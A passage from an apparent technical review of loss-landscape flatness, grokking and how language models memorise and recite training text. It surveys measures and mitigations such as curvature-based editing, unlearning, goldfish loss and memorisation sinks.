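Dinh and colleagues showed that a sharp solution can generalise, but not that rescaling can make any memorising solution flat. In the background section's network, which computes a × b × x, the largest eigenvalue is a² + b² for any pair with a × b = 1, so rescaling can raise it without limit but cannot lower it below 2. Their result also doesn't show that training reaches the sharp solutions that rescaling creates.

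One response is to use a measure that rescaling doesn't change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. In the a × b × x network, the curvature with respect to a is b², so the product is a²b², which is 1 both when a = b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) develops the idea into a measure called relative flatness, which also stays the same when one rescales individual ReLU neurons.

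### Evidence that general solutions have to be flat

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied grokking using relative flatness, a measure that is lower for flatter solutions. They trained two-layer transformers with weight decay on half of a modular arithmetic table for a million steps, and computed the measure at the last layer. It stayed high while the networks only memorised, then dropped sharply at about the time they began to generalise.

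Neural collapse, in which a network's internal features for each class gather around a single point, had already begun during memorisation. When Han and colleagues prevented this clustering in an image classifier, its accuracy on new images didn't change.

To test whether flatness contributes to generalisation or merely accompanies it, Han and colleagues also pushed networks away from flat solutions. They subtracted a multiple of the relative flatness value from the training loss, which rewards sharpness. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images levelled off at around 60%, compared with about 78% at best. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the extra term partway through training, accuracy recovered. In the CIFAR-10 network, the relative flatness value fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. They conclude that relative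 flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

However, the intervention changed more than sharpness. Rewarding sharpness conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, because this measure of sharpness can be high only while the network's predictions are uncertain. The extra term may have lowered the networks' accuracy by keeping their predictions uncertain. Standard regularisation, applied after the term was gone, also helped them recover. A network that classifies 60% of new images correctly, when guessing would give 10%, has learned a good deal of the general rule despite being sharp.

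In Han and colleagues' theory, a flat solution generalises only if the features the network learns from its training data are representative of new data. They add that pushing a network towards flatter solutions than ordinary training finds does little to improve generalisation.

### Networks that are flat but only memorise

In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) directly tested whether flatness can make a network switch to the general rule. Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the sums for training. The networks were trained with weight decay, SAM, both, or neither. Harwani tried nine SAM radii from 0.01 to 1.25 and repeated every combination with five random seeds. A run counted as generalising if its accuracy passed 99% on both the training sums and the held-back ones.

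None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, and neither did any of the 20 runs without regularisation. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% did. Yet the networks trained with SAM alone were by far the flattest. These are the averages for one-layer networks on addition modulo 97:

| Training | Runs that generalised | Final accuracy on held-back sums | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness value |
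|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 of 5 | 26% | 0.0017 | 26.8 |
| SAM only, radius 1.25 | 0 of 5 | 34% | 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.73 | 741 |

The general solutions in the last row are about 75,000 times as sharp as the memorising ones found by SAM alone. They are also far sharper by Han and colleagues' own measure. This counts against both the claim that a network must be flat to generalise and the idea that flatness is enough.

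The two studies' measurements are compatible. Han and colleagues followed networks through training and found that sharpness fell when the networks generalised, whereas Harwani compared the final networks from different training methods. A network can become flatter as it learns the rule and still end up sharper than a different network that has only memorised.

### Flatness that comes from confidence

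Harwani also criticises the measure itself. For the last layer, under cross-entropy loss, Han and colleagues' version works out as

‖W‖² × average of (1 − ‖p‖²) ‖φ‖²

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the list of features that enters it, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. The value can change a lot when the network becomes more confident, even if it still picks the same answers.

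For example, suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the right one a probability of 90%. The factor 1 − ‖p‖² is 0.18. Multiplying W by 5 raises the probability to 99.998% and makes ‖W‖² 25 times as large, but 1 − ‖p‖² shrinks so much that the whole value still falls about 200-fold. Han and colleagues' proof that neural collapse leads to flatness depends on this effect, because the proof allows the last layer's weights to keep growing. A drop in the value during grokking could therefore reflect growing confidence as well as a change of rule.

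The largest Hessian eigenvalue has a similar weakness. As the section on SAM explained, the curvature of cross-entropy loss shrinks as predictions become more confident. Without weight decay, a network that fits its training data can keep becoming more confident. This may account for much of the extreme flatness in Harwani's SAM-only networks, though the study doesn't report how confident they were. If it does, the experiment shows that flatness produced by confidence doesn't lead to the general rule, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of flatness.

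Some of the SAM-only networks may also have learned part of the rule. Their average accuracy on held-back sums ranged from 28% to 45% across settings, while guessing would give about 1%. In one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, average accuracy was 31% without regularisation and as much as 45% with SAM, although the results varied widely between seeds. Longer training might have changed the outcome, since Power and colleagues saw one network without weight decay switch to the general rule after about a million steps.

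### SAM as an accelerator

SAM did not trigger grokking by itself, but it made grokking happen sooner when combined with weight decay. In one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, grokking occurred after an average of 11,169 passes through the data with weight decay alone and 2,798 when SAM at radius 1 was added. The typical speed-up was fourfold. At radius 1.25 it dropped to about 2.5-fold, perhaps because SAM's straight-line estimate of the loss is inaccurate that far from the current weights.

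Each SAM step needs two gradients, so a fourfold speed-up in passes through the data saves about half the computation. In the two-layer networks, the best speed-ups were 2.0-fold and 1.6-fold, so SAM saved no computation there. It did seem to make these networks more stable. With weight decay alone, nine out of ten passed the 99% threshold at some point, but their average accuracy at the end was 82% on one task and 88% on the other. With SAM added, final accuracy averaged close to 100% at nearly every radius.

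Networks that switched faster did not always end up flatter. Among the one-layer networks trained with weight decay, those also trained with SAM at a radius of 0.2 or more ended up sharper than those that were not.

SAM also sped up learning on image and text tasks, including CIFAR-10 and film reviews. Harwani does not claim that flatness alone fails on those tasks, because it is much harder there to isolate what makes a network generalise. The conclusion about weight decay is limited to the AdamW optimiser and full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set. Other researchers have found general solutions with much larger weight norms using a different optimiser.

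### Two networks with the same trace

To explain these results, Harwani built a memorising network and a general one by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. The other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they help to identify the input. Both networks have two layers, and each neuron contributes

a ReLU(w·x + b)

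to the output.

With inputs of d = 10 numbers and n = 100 training examples, the memorising network has one neuron for each example. The neuron's weights w are the example, b is −9, and a is the right answer. On its own example, the overlap w·x is 10, so the ReLU gives 1 and the neuron outputs the right answer. Any other input differs in at least one place, which lowers the overlap to 8 or less, so the neuron outputs 0. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input outside the training set.

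The general network needs only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers. Each neuron has weights of +1 or −1 on those two numbers and 0 on the other eight. Its b is −1, and its a is the product of the two nonzero weights. Exactly one neuron is active on any input, and its output is the right answer.

Weight norm separates the two clearly. Each memorising neuron has ten squared weights of 1, a squared b of 81 and a squared a of 1, which add up to 92, so the 100 neurons have a total squared norm of 9,200. The same sum for each general neuron is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the four general neurons total 16.

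The trace of the Hessian does not separate them at all. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, the Hessian of a network that fits its data exactly is

H = (1/n) × sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ lists how fast the output on example i changes with each weight. In both networks, only one neuron is active on any example. The output changes at a rate of 1 with that neuron's a, and at a rate of +1 or −1 with its b and with each of its ten input weights, including those that are currently 0. The squared length of gᵢ is therefore 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. Averaging over the examples gives a trace of 12 for both networks.

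### Why the general rule is sharper

The largest eigenvalue differs between the two networks, but it is larger for the general one, which makes that network look worse. In the memorising network, each example has its own neuron, so the lists gᵢ involve different weights and are at right angles to each other. The Hessian then has 100 eigenvalues of 12/100 = 0.12 each, so the total curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions.

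In the general network, about 25 examples share each neuron. They have the same first two numbers, so changing the neuron's a, b or either of its two relevant input weights changes all their outputs in the same way. Moving those four weights together has an effect of squared size 4 on each of the 25 examples, which gives an eigenvalue of 25 × 4/100 = 1. The eight irrelevant numbers vary between examples, so they add eight eigenvalues of about 0.25 for each neuron. The four neurons together have four eigenvalues of 1 and 32 of 0.25, which again add up to 12. Real training sets are not perfectly balanced, so the largest eigenvalue will usually be somewhat above 1.

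| | Memorising network | General network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 4 |
| Squared weight norm | 9,200 | 16 |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.12 | about 1 |

The general rule is sharper because its examples share neurons. Disturbing one of those neurons harms performance on a quarter of the training set, while disturbing a memorising neuron harms performance on one example in a hundred.

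Generalising does not guarantee a small weight norm either. Harwani's construction also allows general networks that respond to more numbers than necessary. A network that uses the first eight numbers needs 256 neurons, one for each combination, and has a squared norm of 14,848. It is right on every input, but weight decay would favour the memorising network, whose squared norm is 9,200.

### How SAM can dislodge a memorising solution

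Weight decay and SAM can work together in this construction because shrinking the memorising network makes it sharper. Multiply every w and b by a scale r, and divide every a by r so that the outputs stay the same. The memorising network's largest eigenvalue becomes

(r² + 11/r²) / 100

At r = 1 the eigenvalue is 0.12. At r = 0.5 the squared norm falls from 9,200 to 2,675, but the eigenvalue rises to 0.44 because the larger output weights amplify any change in w or b.

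Gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue exceeds the background section's limit of 2/η. Under a simplified model of SAM, an eigenvalue S acts as if it were S(1 + γS), where γ grows with SAM's radius, so SAM's limit is lower. With η = 2 and γ = 5, the limit is 1 for gradient descent and about 0.36 for SAM. Both methods can settle at the memorising solution when r is 1. Once weight decay has shrunk r to 0.5, the largest eigenvalue there is 0.44, so gradient descent can still stay but SAM cannot.

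This would explain why SAM speeds up the switch only when used with weight decay. But Harwani works out the stability limits only for the memorising network. In the general network with four neurons, the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.87 at any scale r, so with these settings SAM could not settle there either. The argument explains how SAM could leave a memorising solution, but not why it would stay at a general one. It also assumes squared error and two layers, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy loss and transformers.

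### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The same arithmetic helps explain a result in large models. Previous studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the directions a model uses for memorised data look flat once the curvature is averaged over many examples.

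In the hand-built memorising network, the curvature for a single example is 12 along that example's own direction. The other 99 examples have no curvature in that direction, so the average is 0.12. In the general network, many examples contribute curvature along the same direction, so the average stays high. A memorising rule can therefore be sharp by a measure based on single examples and flat by one based on the whole dataset.

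SAM alone may have failed in Harwani's experiments partly because Harwani computed every perturbation from the whole training set. Foret and colleagues found that SAM worked better when fewer examples shared a perturbation, but Harwani did not test smaller groups on modular addition.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues used the finding to edit memorised text out of a trained model. The full Hessian of a large model has far too many entries to compute, so they used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately. The edit of a matrix W works as follows:

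1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the inputs to W and the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs.
2. Compute the matrix A, which describes how the inputs vary together, and the matrix G, which does the same for the gradients.
3. Find the eigenvectors v of A, with eigenvalues μ, and the eigenvectors u of G, with eigenvalues λ. Each pair forms a component uvᵀ of the weight matrix, and its average curvature is approximately λμ.
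4. Write W as a sum of these components. Keep the ones with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If λ is 4 or 1 and μ is 3 or 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first makes up 60% of the total, so an edit that retains 60% keeps only that component. Merullo and colleagues used the same 60% threshold on two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights.

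They tested the edit on passages that the original model could recite, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. The edit reduced the share recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to design the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to remove from a list of memorised passages, reduced recitation to 6.0% on similar passages but only to 60% on the quotations. The curvature edit needs no such list, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

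The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability it gives to the right token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so that probability fell from about 5.3% to 4.4%.

Curvature may not be essential to the effect in this model. Removing the smallest singular components of a few matrices, without using curvature, gave almost the same results, with 3.0% recitation on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations. Curvature helped more clearly in a model with a billion weights, where recitation of the quotations fell to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

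It was also clearer in an image transformer trained with 10% random labels. Editing by curvature cut the share of false labels that the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The network then gave the true class for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. With the simpler edit, it gave the true class for 58.9% of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on new images was 67.8%. The network had evidently learned a general rule that still worked on the mislabelled images once the memorised labels were suppressed.

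### What else the flat directions contain

The edit to the language model damaged some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model gave the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on a harder set of mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection hardly changed. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but stayed about the same on the largest cities of countries.

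A direction is flat on average if few inputs depend on it, whatever its role in processing them. Removing it barely raises the average loss but may seriously impair the model's recall of a rare fact. It is less clear why arithmetic depends on flat directions. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that other text seldom needs, and Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which. Low average curvature therefore suggests that a part of the model has a narrow use, which may or may not be memorisation.

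The edit may also leave some of the memorised text in place. In a test that varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring some of the text back.

### Picking a network at random

Another approach considers how much of the space of possible weights leads to general rules, rather than the shape of the loss around individual solutions. Suppose a learner picks a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the training data, with every weight between −M and M. This learner has no preference for flat solutions or small weights. Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that it still generalises if a much smaller network can explain the data and there are enough training examples.

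The proof compares two volumes. One is the volume of networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. A network that is wrong on a share t of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs therefore has about a 0.00003 chance of fitting 100 examples. Each additional example removes a fixed share of the remaining bad networks.

The other volume belongs to large networks that behave like the small one. A large network of width W and depth D can contain a small network of width w. The small network's weights have to stay near their original values, and the weights from it to the spare neurons must keep those neurons switched off. The remaining weights can take any value, because they only carry the outputs of neurons that are off. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights are therefore constrained. If each constrained weight can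 use a fraction 1/q of its range, these networks take up at least q^(−wWD) of the whole space.

The general networks outweigh the bad ones once e^(−tn) is smaller than q^(−wWD), which happens when

t > wWD ln(q) / n

The logarithm of q can grow with the depth d of the small network, so the error of a randomly chosen network is at most roughly wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the small network's size even though the learner is given no information about that network.

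For example, if a network five units wide explains the data, and the large network is 100 units wide and four layers deep, wWD is 2,000, while the large network has more than 30,000 weights. With ln(q) = 10 and no other constants, the bound on the error falls to 2% at a million examples. Real networks often do well with far fewer examples, so the bound is loose.

The proof does use a kind of flatness. The small network's outputs must stay nearly the same when its weights change slightly, and the more its weights can change this way, the greater the number of large networks that behave like it. But the result depends on the total volume of these large networks, and any one of them could be sharp in some directions.

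Madhow and Wang extend the proof to data with m false labels by adding one narrow bump to the small network per false label, much like the hand-built spike from earlier. The random network has to fit the false labels too, but it can still be right almost everywhere else. When a constant share ε of the labels is false, the bound on the error is roughly Wε. With a width of W = 100 and 1% false labels, the bound is about 100%, which any network would satisfy.

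This learner is impractical because finding a network that fits the data by chance would take far too long. Madhow and Wang study it to isolate what the architecture contributes to generalisation. Gradient descent does not sample uniformly from the solutions, so we can't tell from the theorem which kind of rule it will find.

### More data leads to smaller basins

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volumes around solutions that gradient descent found. From each solution, they moved in 500 random directions and recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. They adjusted the directions for the size of each layer's weights to reduce the rescaling problem. Searching only along straight lines also avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues described.

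They then compared solutions in the loss landscape of a small dataset. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images and another from only 60. Both fit the 60 images, so both are solutions in the landscape those images define. The network trained on 60 images was the flatter solution, with the larger volume around it, but it generalised worse. Networks trained on so few images got about 67% of new digits right, compared with about 98% for those trained on the full set. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

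This fits the argument about random networks. With only 60 examples, many networks that generalise badly still fit the data, and they can take up much more space than the good ones. Adding data rules these networks out. In the image tasks, the solution that training found nearly always had the largest volume of those compared in the same landscape, even though that volume shrank as the dataset grew. For simple networks on handwritten digits, the distance they could move fell by about a third with each tenfold increase in data, which reduces the volume enormously in a space with thousands of dimensions.

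Memorising false labels made solutions sharper, the opposite of the effect of memorising a small dataset. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training set, the resulting solutions had a much smaller volume in the landscape of the original images. On digits, adding wrong labels equal to about 3% of the original dataset was enough to make a visible difference. Sharpness alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish solutions that generalise very well from those that have memorised many errors, since both can be sharp.

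Fan and colleagues saw the volume shrink steadily as a network learning modular addition went from memorising to generalising. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on held-back sums rose greatly. Grokking therefore leads to a sharper solution by this measure, but to a flatter one by Han and colleagues' measure. The studies also used different architectures, with a single-hidden-layer network in Fan and colleagues' work and transformers in Han and colleagues'.

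The volume estimates are rough because, in many dimensions, they depend almost entirely on the longest of the 500 distances. One unusually long distance can make a basin look too large. This mattered little for the image classifiers, because their volumes differed so much. In modular addition, and in a simple task of separating two spirals of points, the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. With larger datasets in these two tasks, training sometimes found a solution whose basin was not the largest.

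### Flatter networks can reveal more about their data

When Fan and colleagues varied only the training method on a fixed dataset, flatter solutions usually did better. SAM found solutions with larger volumes and slightly higher accuracy than AdamW. However, this improvement does not have to come from storing less about individual examples. Kim and colleagues found that SAM raised both test accuracy and memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 (see the section on SAM).

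The added privacy risk also appeared on other images. On a set of medical images of eyes, SAM raised test accuracy from 73.7% to 75.4%, but it also raised the accuracy of an attack that uses the network's confidence to tell which images were in the training set, from 73.4% to 77.1%. On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack, set to wrongly flag one in a thousand images from outside the training set, identified 12.5% of the training images with SAM and 8.8% without it. Other training methods that seek flat solutions had similar effects.

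Kim and colleagues offer an explanation based on a linear model that fits its training data exactly. The labels fix the model's outputs on training examples, so SAM doesn't change them. On new examples, SAM's bias towards low curvature makes the outputs vary less and keeps them closer to zero, where the model is undecided. Suppose training outputs have a size of 4 and outputs on new examples follow a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation is 2, about 4.6% of new examples have outputs of size 4 or more and look like training examples. If SAM reduces the standard deviation to 1.5, about 0.8% do, so the attacker mistakes fewer new examples for training examples.

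An attack can therefore become more successful without the network fitting its training data any more closely. This cannot explain the higher memorisation scores, because they are based on accuracy, not confidence.

Those extra memorised examples may explain why SAM's gains in accuracy came mostly from unusual test images, such as a white tiger. The network's answer on such an image depended on a few training images, often including a near duplicate, so a network that had memorised the duplicate could label the new image correctly. On typical images, where the answer depended on many training images, ordinary training did very slightly better than SAM.

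## Suppressing memorised text without losing facts

Developers of language models worry most about recitation, because the passages a model can reproduce may be private or copyrighted. Ideally, a model would lose the ability to recite a biography but keep the dates in it. The curvature-based edit described in the previous section stopped most recitation but also removed many rare facts.

### Measuring recitation

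The usual test gives a model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. The model uses greedy decoding, which means it always chooses the most probable next token. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses openings of 16, 32 and 50 tokens and checks the same number of tokens after them, while *Hubble* (2025) uses an opening of 50 tokens and checks the next 100. According to earlier work that Álvarez Lucendo reviews, models recite more when they are larger, when the passage appeared more often in training, and when the opening is longer.

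Exact matching misses a copy with one word changed, so many researchers also use ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides the number of words in it by the number in the original. If the original is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", the score is 5/6, or 0.83. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses a similar measure, BLEU, and counts a continuation as copied if it scores at least 0.75.

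A model can also reproduce a passage because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The language model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced 7.5% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data. The rate for unseen articles was about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction.

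Their test turns this comparison into a probability. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability that the model gives to its ending, and the test computes

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. If a training passage outscores all of 999 unseen ones, p is 0.001. The test can detect memorisation that nobody would ever see in practice. For 50-token endings from books, Llama 3.1 70B gave unseen text such low probabilities that a probability as small as 10⁻²¹ could be evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it passes the test and the model is also almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

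### Guessing and recalling

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for the same distinction inside the model. They took 64-token passages for which Pythia, a family of open language models, could recite the second half when given the first. They labelled a passage a guess if it followed a repeating or counting pattern, or if its two halves overlapped heavily. One example is a series of drawing commands in which only the numbers go up. They labelled all other recited passages as recall. One of these is the opening of a news article that appeared 783 times in the training data.

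They then trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into three categories (guess, recall and not memorised), using only the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. If the categories correspond to different mechanisms, the networks should be able to tell them apart. The F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found, was 89.0% for the worst category. An older scheme with four categories, based partly on how often a passage was duplicated, reached 64.7%. Four categories are harder to separate than three, but the gap is still large after adjusting for chance, at about 84% to 53%.

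Guesses depended mostly on the model's lower layers, where attention linked repeated elements in the two halves. Recall depended on the highest layers, where each token drew mainly on the few just before it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not switch off any layers, and it covers only attention in one model family.

The older scheme had a category for passages that a model recites after seeing them only a few times. The classifier often confused these with other passages, and Dentan and colleagues suspect that the model guessed many of them or saw near-duplicates elsewhere in its training data. A method that reduces recitation by making the model worse at guessing would impair a useful skill without protecting anyone's text.

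### General regularisers against recitation

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared 17 ways to reduce memorisation on the same small models. To know exactly what the models had memorised, they planted two kinds of sequence in the training data. They made altered sequences by changing some tokens at random, and triggered sequences by following a particular token with one other token repeated to the end.

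They tested three regularisers during training:

- A spectral norm penalty discourages weight matrices that stretch their inputs a lot, so it is the closest of the three to general smoothing.
- Loss truncation skips the examples with the highest loss, which may be the ones that a model can only memorise.
- Example-tied dropout, covered in the section on weight decay and dropout, gives each example its own removable weights.

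The other remedies act on a trained model. Some fine-tune it on clean data, while others, called unlearning methods, find and delete the weights responsible for memorised sequences. Sakarvadia and colleagues' own unlearning method, BalancedSubnet, penalises deleting weights that the model also uses for other text. The previous section compared this method with the curvature-based edit.

These are the results for a four-layer model trained on number sequences in which a fixed formula gives each term from the one before. The times are in seconds, on top of ordinary training, for the altered and triggered sequences respectively:

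| Method | Altered sequences memorised | Accuracy | Triggered sequences memorised | Accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | – |
| Spectral norm penalty | 0.05% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 14,469 / 2,349 |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 1,554 / 266 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | 41.6% | 0.2% | 36.4% | 5,081 / 1,113 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected and other clean data | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 27 / 27 |
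| BalancedSubnet | 0.06% | 96.1% | 0% | 96.8% | 6 / 6 |

The spectral norm penalty almost eliminated memorisation of the altered sequences but did not reduce memorisation of the triggered ones. This is probably because an altered sequence differs only slightly from what the formula predicts, so a smooth model tends to follow the formula. The trigger is a simple rule that many training examples share, and a model can follow it without its output changing sharply when the input changes slightly.

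On ordinary text, smoothing didn't help even with the altered sequences. In a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia, a lower perplexity means better predictions:

| Method | Altered sequences memorised | Perplexity | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
| Spectral norm penalty | 16.5% | 57.6 | 2,419 |
| Loss truncation | 12.9% | 57.3 | 11,811 |
| Example-tied dropout | 0% | infinite | 2,577 |
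| Fine-tuning on corrected and other clean data | 0% | 51.8 | 3,650 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 93 |

In the paper's table, memorisation of triggered text falls from 100% to 16.5% with the spectral norm penalty and to 13.6% with loss truncation, but according to its discussion, neither method substantially prevented memorisation. The table may contain an error, because the two methods' figures for triggered text are nearly the same as their figures for altered text, for both memorisation and perplexity.

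All the models also had an ordinary penalty on the squared weight norm, which evidently did not stop them from memorising. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that weight decay and dropout do not prevent recitation in large language models. Much heavier weight decay helps models trained on repeated text and might reduce recitation, but the experiments showing that benefit measured loss on new text rather than recitation.

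Unlearning also worked on larger models. In Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, Sakarvadia and colleagues used BalancedSubnet to reduce recitation of known passages from 89.3% to 6.5% in about four minutes. Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. Comparing BalancedSubnet with regularisers is somewhat unfair, because it needs a list of memorised passages and the spectral norm penalty does not.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

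Hans and colleagues' method, goldfish loss, prevents a model from learning some of the links in a passage. The model reads the whole text, but training ignores its predictions for a fixed selection of tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) × sum of Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for tokens left out and 1 for the others, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The selection works as follows:

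1. For each token, take the h tokens just before it, usually 13.
2. Put them through a hash function, which turns them into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same tokens.
3. If the number is below 1/k, leave the token out. With k = 4, this applies to about a quarter of all tokens.

When the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess each token that training left out, and after one wrong guess the rest of its output usually diverges from the original. For example, a model that produces each memorised token with a probability of 0.999 recites 256 tokens without error 77% of the time. If training left out a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those correctly 95% of the time, the figure drops to 1%.

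Hashing ensures that every copy of a passage has the same gaps, even when the copies appear on web pages with different headers. If the gaps changed at random, the model would eventually train on every token. The value of h also matters. With h = 7, the gap could fall on "Power" every time the phrase "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" appeared, so the model might never learn how the name ends.

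Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. It memorised 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none with goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 articles, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training text. A model with 1.1 billion weights, trained with goldfish loss at k = 3 or k = 4, reproduced the articles about as poorly as a model that had never seen them. In 81% of cases at k = 4, the goldfish-trained model made its first mistake at a token that training had left out. Random gaps led to only slightly more memorisation than fixed ones, so the hashing may matter less than claimed.

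The models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The main drawback is that they learn less from each text. At k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

Goldfish loss suppresses exact wording much more than content. On a measure of similarity in meaning, continuations scored 97% from a model with ordinary training, 75% from one trained with goldfish loss, and 5% from one that had never seen the text. This helps retain facts but leaves a risk of close paraphrase. *ParaPO* (2025), which trains a finished model to avoid copying, similarly reduced literal copying but had little effect on non-literal copying. An attacker can still use a goldfish model's predictions to identify what it was trained on. An attack that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unseen articles identified 99.8% of the training articles with ordinary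 training and 88.5% with goldfish loss at k = 4.

### Goldfish loss in larger models

Later tests show that goldfish loss also works at a much larger scale. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving only 2% of tokens out of the loss was enough to suppress memorised text. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights had ROUGE-L scores above 0.95 on most test passages, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

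The developers of Apertus, a pair of open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion weights, used goldfish loss throughout pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they inserted public-domain books into the training data up to 128 times each, yet the average ROUGE-L score was about 0.18, the same as for books the models had not seen.

The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 test passages, which scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which appear all over the web in slightly different forms. A single extra line break changes the hash, so different copies have gaps in different places and together they cover the whole text.

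Goldfish loss also cannot remove text that a model has already memorised. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used it in further training of models with 70 and 405 billion weights, leaving half of the tokens out of the loss. Recitation stayed close to the level for unseen text but rose slightly in the larger model, which had probably memorised some of the omitted tokens during its original training.

Simpler methods can be competitive in fine-tuning. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), models memorised 6.05% of the tested text with goldfish loss and 5.45% with a regulariser based on short word sequences. Both methods reduced performance by a similar amount. Stopping training early left 8.29% memorised and reduced performance more.

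### Directing memorisation into removable neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, let the model memorise but control where it does so, because memorised text is hard to remove afterwards. They trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories that each appeared 128 times. When they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories, existing methods could remove the memorised material with little damage to the model's predictions on new stories. Repeated stories without these strings were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage.

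Their explanation is that the model can store natural text using features it needs for language in general. They prove that gradient descent in a simplified linear network will not store a natural passage in a separate direction, because it favours a small weight norm in that network and reusing existing features requires less norm. In this setting, a preference for small weights makes memorisation harder to separate from general ability. This differs from modular addition, where Doshi and colleagues found that the network used largely separate neurons for false labels and the general rule.

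Ghosal and colleagues first tried a strict division, in which repeated stories could change only one group of neurons and all other stories only another. The general neurons then learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorising neurons also still harmed the model, because the general neurons had learned to work alongside them. Their solution, memorisation sinks, is less strict:

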